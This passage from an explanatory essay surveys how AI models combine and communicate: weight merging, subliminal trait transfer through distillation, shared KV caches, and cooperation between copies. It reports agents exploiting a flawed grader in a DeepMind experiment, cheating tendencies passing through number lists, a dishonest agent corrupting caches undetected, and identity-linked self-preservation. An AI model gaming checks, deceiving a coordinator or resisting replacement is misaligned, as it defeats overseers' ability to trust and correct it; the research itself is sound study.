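where λ sets how strongly to apply them. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the original, 0.56 in a law expert and 0.47 in a chip-design expert. The changes are +0.06 and −0.03, so with λ at 1, the merged weight is 0.53. Horoi and colleagues point out that the simplest form of DiLoCo uses this same formula over and over, with a short period of training between merges.

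In the example, the two experts needed opposite changes to the same weight, and merging gave neither the change it needed. Researchers call this interference. A popular method called TIES discards the smallest changes and then, for each weight, keeps only the changes in the direction with the larger total. In the example, it would keep the law expert's change and drop the chip-design expert's. That can work well if the chip-design expert hardly needed its change, but if both experts needed theirs, the merged model still loses one.

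### How far experts can drift before merging fails

Hanson predicted that copies of a mind would become hard to merge after adapting to different jobs. Merging experiments test a modest version of this prediction, and their results partly support it.

*From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, a 2025 study, found that experts fine-tuned for longer did better on their own tasks but worse when merged. Vision experts reached 88.4% on their own tasks after 256 steps and 90.0% after 2,048, but merging the longer-trained experts gave results about 3 percentage points worse with three common methods and about 1 point worse with more elaborate ones. Language experts improved from 78.2% to 81.9% over the same period, but their merged results fell by at least 2.4 points with every method.

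*Model Merging* (2026) offers an explanation. An expert's first pass through its data moves the weights in the direction given by its gradient at the original model, so adding several experts' first changes is like taking one training step on all their tasks together. Later changes depend on where each expert has already moved, so they suit the other experts less and less. This also explains why DiLoCo works, since it merges the copies before they have moved far.

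Drift is not always harmful, though. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) studied larger language models and also found that plain averaging works best with experts that have had relatively little training. But TIES gave better results with longer training, probably because it removes much of the noise that averaging leaves in. The limit therefore depends partly on the method, and better methods may raise it.

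The number of models being merged also matters. *DivMerge* (2025) tested every combination of two to seven tasks and found that merged models did worse as the number of tasks rose, though its own method lost less than others. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) merged up to nine experts, each in a different field, and got about 90% of the possible gain from six. Larger models needed fewer experts to get close to their best result. They also made fewer errors after merging, but that is weaker evidence that they merge more easily, since larger models usually make fewer errors anyway.

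*Will it Merge?* (2026) may have the most telling result for Hanson's argument. It found that merging did less damage on tasks that the original model already did well. Merging is therefore riskiest for skills the experts had to learn from scratch, which are the main reason for having specialists. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) adds that merged models usually inherit their parents' weaknesses along with their strengths, and that results depend heavily on whether the starting models are compatible.

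Developers can prepare for a merger. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) adapted experts so that their changes would interfere less with each other, then counted how many of each expert's correct answers the merged model also got right. The count rose in 20 of 25 comparisons and fell in four. Something similar might help Hanson's lawyer and chip designer, if their company planned from the start to recombine them.

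Hanson was right that specialising makes copies harder to merge, but the loss is gradual and often small. The experiments used a few thousand steps of fine-tuning, which is much milder than the years of separate work he had in mind. The researchers also scored skills, so their results don't show what happens when the experts' goals conflict. Adding two opposed changes might produce a model that compromises between the goals, favours one, or pursues neither well.

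### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Models that cannot merge their weights can still learn from each other through distillation, in which one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher. This is the machine version of the education that Hinton calls slow and painful, and it works between models of any design. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that distillation can transfer far more than the outputs seem to contain if the two models are related.

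Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything except numbers, then trained a student model on the rest. The student began to name the owl as its favourite animal, an effect they called subliminal learning. It worked when teacher and student came from the same original model, but not, for example, between GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

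Their explanation is that imitating the teacher's outputs pulls a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher's weights (summarised in Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*). A toy model with two weights shows how. Suppose the model's answers to number questions depend on the sum of the weights, but its liking for owls depends only on the second. The original model has weights of 1 and 1. Learning to love owls changes the teacher's weights to 1.2 and 1.4, so its number answer rises from 2 to 2.6. A student that starts at 1 and 1 and trains only to answer 2.6 will raise both weights equally, to 1.3 and 1.3. Its liking for owls has risen from 1 to 1.3, although it has never seen a question about owls. A student built differently might answer number questions with weights that don't affect its liking for owls, and the same training would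 then leave that liking unchanged.

Chance may largely determine which weights do both jobs. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student, and the trait passed between them more easily. The noise carried no meaning, but it gave the two models more accidental connections in common.

Some researchers doubted that the effect was robust. Many of the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and that it often disappeared if the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. But Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that full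 training needs more data. With about 26,000 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a fully trained student named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest add-on. With 500,000 lists, full training also passed on the preference strongly.

Skills and cheating can also pass this way, not just a fondness for cats. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another test, the teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Students trained only on its number lists, including its probabilities for each next number, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

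### How much ancestry matters

Dubiński and colleagues also tried passing the letter-counting skill from a Qwen model to one from the Nemotron family. The Nemotron student scored 9.5%, barely different from the 9.3% of a student whose teacher had no special skill. Direct training on letter counting brought it to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning the skill. Similarly, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

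Tang and colleagues have the most detailed evidence, because they used small models whose histories they could compare. They trained student models on number lists from teacher models with a favourite animal, then counted how many students preferred that animal more than every control student did. The control students' teachers had no such preference. The gains in the table are increases in the probability of naming the animal.

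| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Common ancestry is therefore not strictly necessary, but the effect is usually tiny without it. A distant common ancestor is also much less useful than a recent one. The models in the second row began with identical random weights but read their training text in a different order, and most of the effect was gone. This fits the merging results, in which experts combine best soon after they separate.

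Ancestry mattered much less when the student could see the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Preferences then passed between unrelated models too, and related pairs had no consistent advantage. But these probabilities include the one for the animal's name, so they partly reveal the preference directly. In a version of the experiment that used only the teacher's most likely words, Tang and colleagues removed animal names from what the student learned. Some of the preference still passed between copies of the same model, but almost none passed from one model to a larger one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that broader text can also carry a preference between unrelated models, and Feng and colleagues report evidence that such text contains faint clues to its meaning.

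With current methods, two models need a fairly recent common ancestor to combine their weights directly or absorb each other's traits from seemingly meaningless data. Otherwise, they have to rely on signals that both can learn to interpret, such as text or word probabilities. A fast connection does not remove this requirement, just as hearing their partners' shorthand clearly did not help the newcomers in Weber and Camerer's experiment until they learned what it meant.

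Ancestry therefore matters differently for AI systems than for animals. Full siblings have partly shared interests because they share genes. Two models fine-tuned from the same original share a way of encoding what they know, but their developers may have trained them for opposite purposes. The models' compatibility can be a weakness, because a student model that can pick up a related teacher's skills can also pick up its tendency to cheat. The sea squirt *Botryllus* runs a similar risk, since the colonies it can fuse with are also the ones whose cells can take over its reproduction.

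## What shared activations and memories carry

Instances of the same model have identical weights, so they don't need to merge them. They differ in what they have read and worked out so far, and most of that is in their KV caches. Passing a cache from one instance to another is a form of latent communication, in which models exchange activations instead of text.

### Handing over a cache

A language model passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers. Each layer computes the token's keys and values, which are lists of numbers stored in the cache. When the model reaches a later token, it uses the earlier tokens' keys to calculate a weight for each of them, then takes the weighted average of their values. For example, if one earlier token has a value of 10 and gets 75% of the weight, and another has a value of 2 and gets the other 25%, the result is 8.

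This calculation is the same whichever instance produced a key or a value. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, used this to build LatentMAS, in which instances of one model work on a question together. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver take turns. After the planner reads the question, the system takes the output of the planner's last layer, adjusts it to resemble an ordinary input, and feeds it back in as if it were the next token. It does this up to 80 times, so the planner can think without writing its thoughts down.

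At each layer, the system then puts the planner's keys and values from that layer in front of the critic's own. The critic continues from there and passes on the enlarged cache. Only the solver writes text. This is close to what Levin describes in cells joined by gap junctions, because the receiver processes the sender's entries exactly as it processes its own.

Zou and colleagues compared this with the same sequence of agents exchanging text. Across nine tests, LatentMAS was 2.8% more accurate on average and four times as fast. Its accuracy ranged from 1.6 percentage points lower to 5.4 points higher, depending on the model and the test.

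The caches are enormous. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, has 36 layers. Each layer has 8 key-value heads, which work in parallel, and each head produces a key and a value of 128 numbers for every token. The cache for one token therefore contains

36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 73,728 numbers.

At 16 bits each, that is about 1.2 million bits. The model's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so identifying one takes about 17 bits.

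### Translating between different models

A model normally can't use a cache from a model with different weights. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to translate one model's cache for another. Both models read the same question, and the translator combines their caches and adds the result to the receiving model's cache. It pairs the two models' layers starting from the last and working backwards, and it learns which of the receiver's layers to leave unchanged. Only the translator changes during training.

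With a small Qwen3 model as the receiver and three different senders, accuracy averaged 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than when the sender wrote text. In one comparison, the exchange took 445 milliseconds instead of 1,596. Nearly all of the saving came from skipping an 80-token message that took 1,312 milliseconds to write.

But much of the improvement did not depend on the sender being a different model. On four tests, the receiver alone averaged 37.0%, and adding a different model through the translator raised this to 48.0%. When Fu and colleagues used a copy of the receiver as the sender, the average was 46.4%. The copy had no knowledge that the receiver lacked, so about 9.4 of the 11 points must have come from the translator's training and the extra computation.

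*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 methods of latent communication. Some pass an average of the input vectors for all the words the sender might have chosen next, which preserves some of the sender's uncertainty. Others pass hidden states, the outputs of whole layers, and many pass KV caches. Liu also distinguishes messages meant to help agents collaborate from caches that a system reuses only to avoid repeating a computation, though the two can look identical as data.

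### Why a large message can carry little information

When an instance of Qwen3-8B reads a 1,000-token contract, its cache for the contract is about 1.2 billion bits, but the text itself is at most about 17,000 bits. Another instance could compute the same cache from the text, so receiving the cache can give it no more than about 17,000 bits of new information about the contract. The same reasoning applies to LatentMAS's wordless thoughts, because the planner computes them from its text by a fixed procedure that another instance could repeat.

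Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026) rely on the same idea in *Agent Primitives*. They assume that receiving a cache is roughly equivalent to reading the text that produced it, provided the two instances have the same weights. The receiver does not have to process the text, and the sender does not have to summarise it.

Sharing a cache instead of a written summary can matter a great deal when the sender does not know what the receiver needs, because a summary might leave out the relevant fact. In *KVComm*, Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025) gave a document to one model and a question about it to another, without showing the sender the question. The receiver could use the sender's cache without a translator because the two models were versions of the same original. Shi and colleagues passed on only the layers in which the receiver gave the document the most weight, with a preference for layers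 near the middle of the model.

In a test of one pair of Llama models, the receiver answered questions about several articles, and its answers were scored from 0 to 1 by how well their words matched the correct answers. The receiver scored 0.23 with no message and 0.43 after exchanging text with the sender. It scored 0.46 when given 30% of the layers of the sender's cache, 0.65 when given 70%, and 0.73 when it read the articles itself. Sharing a large part of the cache therefore worked better than exchanging text, but not as well as reading the articles.

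Sharing fewer layers can work better. In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) modified LatentMAS to pass on only one layer of the cache, chosen in advance for each model. This made the messages 28 to 36 times smaller and raised accuracy by up to 23.3 points. Most of a full cache can evidently be useless to the receiver, or even harmful.

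### Replacing a cache with one from another question

If a group does better when its members share caches, the members may be using each other's work, or something else about the procedure may be helping. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, separated these explanations by giving the receiver a cache that the sender had produced for a different question, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The swapped cache was as well formed as the original, so the difference in accuracy shows how much the receiver gained from having the cache for the right question.

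Cheng and colleagues first tested questions that the receiver could not answer alone. The sender saw four pairs of invented words, such as "invyqqz" and "zevrlel". The receiver saw one word and had to choose its partner from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They also tried a cache made from four irrelevant pairs, a cache of zeros, and writing the correct pairs in the receiver's prompt. The table shows the share of correct answers over three runs of 500 questions each.

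| What the receiver got | LatentMAS | KVComm | Cache-to-Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right cache | 100% | 32% | 23% |
| A cache with irrelevant pairs | 24% | 24% | 21% |
| Another question's cache | 11% | 23% | 23% |
| A cache of zeros | 2% | 24% | 6% |
| The right pairs as text | 100% | 100% | 100% |

LatentMAS clearly transmitted the facts. When the receiver was given the cache from another question, it did worse than guessing because it used the facts in that cache, and about 64% of its answers were the ones that would have been correct for the other question. LatentMAS also worked when Cheng and colleagues put the facts into short paragraphs, and in four other models, which got 84% to 100% correct. But four pairs of words fit easily into a prompt, so the cache had no advantage over text here.

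KVComm transmitted some of the facts, though its effect was about a tenth as large. Cheng and colleagues used it with roughly 30% of the layers, a setting that had also done much worse than 70% in Shi's tests. They detected no transfer of the facts through Cache-to-Cache. This may be because Fu and colleagues trained the translator with both models reading the same text, so it never had to carry facts that only the sender had seen.

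Cheng and colleagues then used standard tests, in which the receiver also sees the full question and can often answer it alone. On these tests, the right cache gave almost no advantage over a wrong one. Qwen3-8B solved 93.7% of school maths problems with either cache. On school science, it scored 96.6% with the right cache and 97.0% with a wrong one. On medical exam questions, it scored 75.2% with the right cache and 74.8% with a wrong one.

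They tested three sizes of Qwen3 on maths and science, and the middle size also on medicine. In all seven cases, they ruled out an advantage of more than 2.8 points for the right cache. They chose this limit because it matches the gain that Zou and colleagues reported for LatentMAS over text. The only advantage they detected was 1.5 points, for the smallest model on maths. They detected none in a Mistral model, but those results were too uncertain to rule out an advantage that large.

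On the medical questions, replacing the sender's cache with one from another question lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, which suggests that the sender's thoughts about the specific question added little. Replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, so a test that used only zeros could have made those thoughts seem valuable. Part of that drop may be damage caused by the zeros, because keys of zero still get some weight in the average and their zero values dilute the receiver's own.

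*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026), a slightly earlier audit of LatentMAS, avoids this problem by including a receiver that gets no message. It divides a cache's effect into the part that a cache from another problem would also produce and the part that only the cache from the same problem produces. The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for school maths and harder competition maths.

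| Test | Model | Effect of another problem's cache | Extra effect of the right cache | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Qwen3-4B | −6.2 | +5.2 | −1.0 |
| School maths | Qwen3-8B | +4.0 | −2.3 | +1.7 |
| Competition maths | Qwen3-4B | +8.3 | +6.7 | +15.0 |
| Competition maths | Qwen3-8B | +8.1 | +1.9 | +10.0 |

The total in the first row is close to zero because two larger effects nearly cancel. On competition maths, even a cache from the wrong problem raised accuracy by about 8 points. Harder problems may also leave more room for the right cache to help, which would explain why the smaller model gained more from it than Cheng and colleagues found on easier tests. But Zhang and Emu used only 40 to 100 problems for each of these comparisons, so their numbers are much less certain.

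They also replaced the sender's cache with one that the receiver had made from the same problem. For the larger model on competition maths, the sender's cache was 10 points better, so a separate agent seemed to add something. For the smaller model on school maths, it was 2 points worse, which could easily be chance.

Both audits conclude that a better score does not prove that the agents have shared their thoughts. The best evidence of transfer comes from cases in which one agent knows something another needs, the situation team theory describes. If every agent has read the same question, sharing caches can do little more than give one model extra time to compute.

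### One dishonest member

In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) studied groups whose members knew different things. They divided the clues to each of 65 puzzles among several specialists, all instances of the same model. Each specialist wrote a short statement for a coordinator. In some groups, the coordinator also received the specialists' full caches, about 279 megabytes per puzzle.

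When everyone was honest, groups that shared caches solved 34% of the puzzles, and groups that used only the short statements solved 23%. With so few puzzles, the difference could be due to chance, but a larger model showed a similar gain, and so did both models on 7,405 questions about pairs of articles. The caches probably carried some of the missing clues, because in 10 of the 21 puzzles that the sharing groups solved in a follow-up test, leaving out one particular specialist made the answer wrong. But a single model that read all the clues solved only 28%, so access to more clues cannot fully explain the gain.

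Brito and Baquero then made one specialist in each group dishonest. It either argued for a wrong answer or passed on a corrupted cache. In the groups that used text, it passed on a corrupted written statement instead of a cache.

| What one member did | Groups sharing caches | Groups using text |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated honestly | 32% | 23% |
| Argued for a wrong answer | 23% | 32% |
| Sent a corrupted message | 0% | 29–31% |

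(The honest cache-sharing groups scored 32% instead of 34% because Brito and Baquero ran them again for this comparison.) The text groups scored higher with a dishonest member only by chance, which can shift scores this much on a test with 65 puzzles. The cache-sharing groups' scores fell far too much for chance to explain. A larger model was more resistant to one form of corruption, falling from 42% to 20%, but it also dropped to zero with the other.

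The coordinator could not detect the problem by reading the dishonest specialist's written statement, which still looked normal. A check for unusually large numbers in a cache caught crude corruption in every puzzle, and accuracy recovered once the system discarded the flagged caches. A more careful attack passed the check every time and left the group solving only 8% of the puzzles. That attack required access to the coordinator's weights, which outsiders would not normally have.

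A cryptographic check can detect changes to a cache after an honest member has sent it. In Brito and Baquero's tests, it rejected all 295 altered caches and accepted all 774 genuine ones. It cannot help if the sender is dishonest, because the sender can certify its own corrupted cache as genuine.

A coordinator can compare a written claim with what other members say, but it has no similar way to judge 279 megabytes of numbers. Sharing caches can give a group more information, but also gives any member with different goals more power over the rest. Groups that communicate this way may therefore need common interests even more than groups that talk, which bears on the idea that a richer connection could unite agents with different goals.

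### Shared files as a common memory

Agents can also leave information where others will find it. Several coding agents can work on one program by reading and changing the same files and keeping shared notes about what remains to be done. This is stigmergy, the process by which termites build mounds. A failing automated test can prompt the next agent that finds it to fix the fault. The agents do not have to contact each other or even run at the same time.

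Files can hold much more than a pheromone trail. An agent can explain in one why it rejected a design, so that others don't try it again. A shared file can also provide the record of past decisions that List and Pettit's groups need to stay consistent. A file outlasts the instance that wrote it, and any model that can read text can use it, while a cache is useful only to a model with compatible weights or a translator.

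But notes do not fade as pheromones do. Suppose one agent writes that a program stores prices in dollars, and another later changes the program to use cents. Until somebody corrects the note, every agent that trusts it will get prices wrong by a factor of 100. Mistakes can also accumulate. If each new note has a 5% chance of introducing an error, and each relies on the one before, a chain of ten has about a 60% chance of being error-free. Agents can limit this by checking notes against the program itself, much as scout bees inspect a nest site before they dance for it.

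Irrelevant notes can cause errors even if they are true. Jin and colleagues took Qwen3-8B's reasoning on 100 maths problems it had solved, inserted sentences from unrelated problems, and gave the result to another instance to continue. Given the reasoning as text, the second instance solved all 100 problems with no inserted sentences, 73 with three and 40 with 25. Given a cache instead, it solved all 100 with three inserted sentences and 77 with 25.

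A reader may also miss something important in a long file. In another test, Jin and colleagues put an instruction to answer in Chinese in the middle of a long text. The model followed it 16% of the time after receiving the text, but 73% of the time after receiving a cache. Such large differences are surprising if caches and text are roughly equivalent for identical models, and they may come from how the researchers arranged the two kinds of message. The test shows that a cache can transmit instructions as well as facts, so a receiver might take on part of the sender's task without being asked to in words.

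Groups that share caches can have a separate memory as well. *SkillMem* (2026) adds a compact external memory of skills to the LatentMAS system.

### Reading something and learning it

A note affects only the instances that have it in their context, where it takes up space, whereas training changes the weights and so can affect every later instance, whatever that instance is reading. If 10,000 instances each need a 1,000-token note, they have to process 10 million tokens in total, unless they share a cache. If the model learned the note's contents in training, the instances don't need to read it.

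Notes are much easier to correct than weights. Someone can change a line in a file, and the next instance to open it will read the new version. There is no simple way to find and edit the same fact among a trillion weights, and retraining on one subject can change behaviour on another, as it did for the models that developed a preference for owls after training on lists of numbers.

A text can still affect a model's answer after the model can no longer look it up. Fu and colleagues gave a model worked examples before a question, which raised its accuracy from 58.4% to 63.4%. When they let the model read both but deleted the examples' part of the cache before it answered, accuracy was still 62.3%, so the examples must have changed how the model represented the question. The weights stayed the same, so a new instance would have to read the examples again or receive the cache.

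## Whether AI systems that share a model act as one agent

Instances with identical weights can have different goals and different information, so sharing a model does not guarantee that they act as one agent. It is also not obvious what that agent would consist of.

### Candidates for the unit

Pando, an aspen grove in Utah, has about 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from a single root system. Counting by trunk gives thousands of trees, but a geneticist might count the whole grove as one. AI systems are similarly hard to count. A person talking to a chatbot could be talking to any of the units below.

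| Unit | What it includes | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | One running copy and its context | Deleting the conversation |
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | Deleting every copy of the file |
| Persona | The character that the model displays | Training the model to behave differently |
| Model family | Successive versions of a model | Abandoning the whole line |
| Collective | All the instances running at one time | Switching them all off |
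| Model with its surroundings | The model, its tools, its memory and the people it works with | Taking away the memory and tools |

People seldom face this problem because a person's body, memories and character normally stay together. In AI systems, the weights, conversation history and persona can be separated. A new instance has the same weights as an earlier one but none of its conversation history, and a developer can train a different model to imitate the same persona.

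What self-preservation would mean for an AI depends on what it identifies with. An AI that identified with its weights might resist being replaced by a newer version, while one that identified with its model family could regard the replacement as growing older. An instance that identified with the collective might accept its own deletion, much as a worker bee dies defending the hive.

*Models differ in identity propensities* reports experiments on which of these units models accept as their identity. The researchers gave each of 13 models a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, that either described one of the six units as the model's identity or just gave the model's name and called it an AI assistant. They then told the model that its identity might be switched and asked it to rate all seven descriptions from 1 to 5. The descriptions had neutral labels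 and appeared in random order, and the model had to give its reasons before its ratings.

The models mostly preferred whatever identity they had been assigned. On average, they rated each of the six units above 4.4 when it was their own, and made it their first choice at least 75% of the time. Those given the bare description wanted to switch 84% of the time, and 11 of the 13 then rated the persona highest. The models differed most in how they rated the collective. GPT-4o rated it among its favourites, but GPT-5.2 never made it its first choice, even when the prompt had assigned it. The researchers suspect that developers trained later models not to adopt personas that spread between conversations, and that this training also made the models less inclined to identify as a collective.

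These ratings measure models' stated preferences, which may largely reflect their instructions. *incoherent ai identities can also be stable* extended the experiments and found that models can keep preferring a self-contradictory identity even when offered a coherent one, although the effect is weaker in more capable models. A model's description of itself as part of a collective is therefore weak evidence that the collective exists as an agent.

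But the description can affect what a model does. The team that ran the first set of experiments also reported that telling a model to identify with a different unit can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. If so, developers partly choose the unit when they write the prompt.

### How identical copies come to want different things

Suppose a car dealer and a customer use the same model to negotiate the price of a used car. The dealer tells one instance to get the highest price it can, and the customer tells another to get the lowest. The two instances have identical weights, but if they follow their instructions, they have opposite goals, because every $100 that one gains for its user costs the other user $100.

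Instances with the same instructions can also diverge. One might spend a week designing a program and fill its context with reasons for the design, while another finds a security fault and proposes starting again. Developers may also train some copies further, so that even their weights no longer match. Resetting copies to a saved state, as Shulman suggested, limits this divergence, but it would not resolve the conflict between the car dealer's and the customer's instances, which disagree from the start.

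Cells in a body also receive different signals and have different histories. But a liver cell cannot reproduce apart from the body, so it gains no lasting benefit from harming the body. Identical weights do not make instances depend on each other in this way. The developer decides how many copies to run, and neither instance in the negotiation has a stake in that decision unless training has given it one.

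Identical weights give instances similar tendencies, but these can cause conflict. If a developer trains a model to win at chess, two copies playing each other will both try to win, and only one can. Copies share an interest only if they aim for the same outcome in the world, such as a proof of a particular theorem, regardless of which copy produces it.

### Experiments on cooperation between copies

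When their interests conflict, copies have the advantage that each can predict what the other will do. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two copies of a program that get the same input and use no randomness must make the same choice, so they can only get 3 each or 1 each, which seems to favour cooperating.

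The same reasoning can apply to players that are merely similar. If the other player makes the same choice with probability p, then on average

cooperating earns 3p

defecting earns p + 5(1 − p).

Cooperating earns more if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers and game theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, because one player's choice does not cause the other's.

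Many language models behave as if similarity to the other player were a reason to cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models in a prisoner's dilemma, with and without telling them how similar they were to the other player. Without this information, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching completely somewhere between 60% and 80%. But a newer GPT model defected at every level. A Claude model cooperated in 70% of its decisions when the stated similarity was 80%, and in none at higher levels. The study took only ten samples of each decision, so the exact percentages are rough.

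*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) uses a longer game. In each of 20 rounds, two models each receive 10 points and decide how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so every point put in returns 0.8 to each player. Each model gets 16 points per round if both put in everything and 10 if neither puts in anything, but in any one round a model does better by keeping its points.

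Long and Teplica told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or itself. In the first two studies, the claim that it was playing itself was false, since GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 was playing Qwen3. Some system prompts told both players to put the common good first, and others told both to maximise their own points. The table shows how many more points per round each model contributed, on average, when told it was playing itself.

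| Model | First study, common good | First study, own points | Second study, common good | Second study, own points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the first study, selfish models became more generous when told they were playing against themselves, while public-spirited models became less generous. Long and Teplica suggest that the public-spirited models may have become wary of being exploited. But the first study also reminded the models every round who their opponent was, and in one game Sonnet complained about the seventh reminder. Most of the effect disappeared in the second study, which dropped the reminders, reworded the instructions and no longer asked for reasons.

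A third study used real copies, with four instances of one model in each game. Sonnet instances instructed to seek the common good contributed up to about 2.5 points more when told they were playing copies. Selfish Qwen3 instances also contributed up to 2.5 points more, but selfish Llama instances contributed less in later rounds, and GPT-4o showed no significant difference. The players were copies in every game, so the differences came from being told this, not from sharing weights alone.

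Other experiments also suggest that models respond to the label. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied teams of different models whose prompts named each member's model family. When the researchers gave some members the wrong label, the models favoured the family named in the prompt, regardless of which model was actually there. Cooperation that depends on a label is easy to exploit, because a rival can use the same label.

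*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models across ten games. Most models cooperated with copies of themselves at about the highest rate they reached with any partner, so copies usually cooperate at least as much as different models do. But some models, such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, almost never cooperated, and two copies of a model that always defects will defect against each other.

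*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that models' regard for other agents is concentrated within their own family, but did not establish how far this would lead them to collude. These results make it likely that copies would often cooperate more easily than unrelated models would. They give much less support to the idea that copies treat each other's gains as their own.

### Coordination without messages

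Agents that want the same thing may still fail because they lack information, as the language models in *TeamGym* did when researchers divided the facts among them. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) studied agents that shared a goal but could not communicate at all.

Each agent in a group picks a whole number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They do not see each other's numbers or know how many agents there are.

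Acting alike is a handicap in this game. Suppose the target is 55 and ten agents all pick 5, for a total of 50. When they are told that this is too low, they all move to 6 and reach 60. That is too high, so they all go back to 5, and they can repeat this forever. They would win if five of them picked 5 and the other five picked 6. A single agent that chose the total could find any number from 1 to 100 in at most seven guesses by halving the range each time, so the game is hard because the choice is divided among the agents.

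In 7,150 preliminary games with GPT-4.1, each extra group member lowered the odds of winning by about 8%. At that rate, the odds for a group of 15 are a little over a third of those for a group of three. Human groups also find the game harder as they get larger.

Riedl then ran 600 games with groups of ten agents, 200 with each of three prompts. The first prompt gave only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, occupation, personality traits and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

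To test whether a group was more than a collection of agents, Riedl asked how well its present state predicted its next one, much as Engel and Malone did with human groups. One of the measures was

I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + I(X₂; V′) + … + I(X₁₀; V′)].

V is the amount by which the group's total misses the target, V′ is the same error in the next round, and each X is one agent's number. A positive result means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the members' separate contributions do. Like Engel and Malone's formula, this formula tends to give identical behaviour a low score.

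The typical score was above zero with all three prompts. But only about 3.5% of individual games passed the usual significance test, no more than chance would produce, so this result depends on pooling many games.

A second measure distinguished the prompts more clearly. Riedl calculated how much information three agents' numbers together provided about the group's next error. After correction for bias, this was essentially zero with the first two prompts, but clearly positive when agents had personas and thought about one another. Agents in these groups also took on more distinct and lasting roles. However, a third agent added almost no information beyond the best pair, so most of the coordination was within pairs.

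The prompt that produced the most coordination did not produce significantly more wins. Riedl found that groups did better when their members both followed a common direction and made different contributions, but neither helped by itself. A further analysis suggested that thinking about others improved performance indirectly, but the result fell just short of statistical significance.

Three larger models from other developers gave similar results. A small Llama model usually failed to escape the cycle of overshooting and undershooting. Agents running Qwen3 sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about what the others would do.

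Riedl's experiments are good evidence that a prompt can turn copies into a more integrated group without giving them any way to talk, but they do not show that integration makes the group an effective agent. Riedl tested only one task and warns against reading the results as evidence of sophisticated thought or consciousness.

### Copies that divided over cheating

A team of agents can also fail because their goals diverge, even if they began with the same model and instructions. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematics problems. Their instructions forbade cheating. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a library that displayed every accepted solution.

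After 57 minutes, the agents had solved 37 problems. One of them then found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to "solve" the other 34. DeepMind sorted the agents by what they did:

| Response | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Exploited the flaw | 9% |
| Hesitated, then exploited it | 5% |
| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Never learned of it | 62% |

Of the 100 agents, 62 never found out what was happening. The other 38 knew about the flaw, and 24 of them objected while 14 cheated. Better communication would have informed the 62, but some of them might then have cheated too. The library had already helped to spread the cheating method.

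The experiment's rules gave the copies a reason to compete. A problem left the pool as soon as the grader accepted a solution, so an agent working on a real proof could lose the problem to one that cheated. Some of the agents that changed their minds had repeatedly lost problems this way. Others saw the grader accept false proofs and decided that the threat of rejection was a bluff. Small differences in what the agents saw were evidently enough to set some of them against others.

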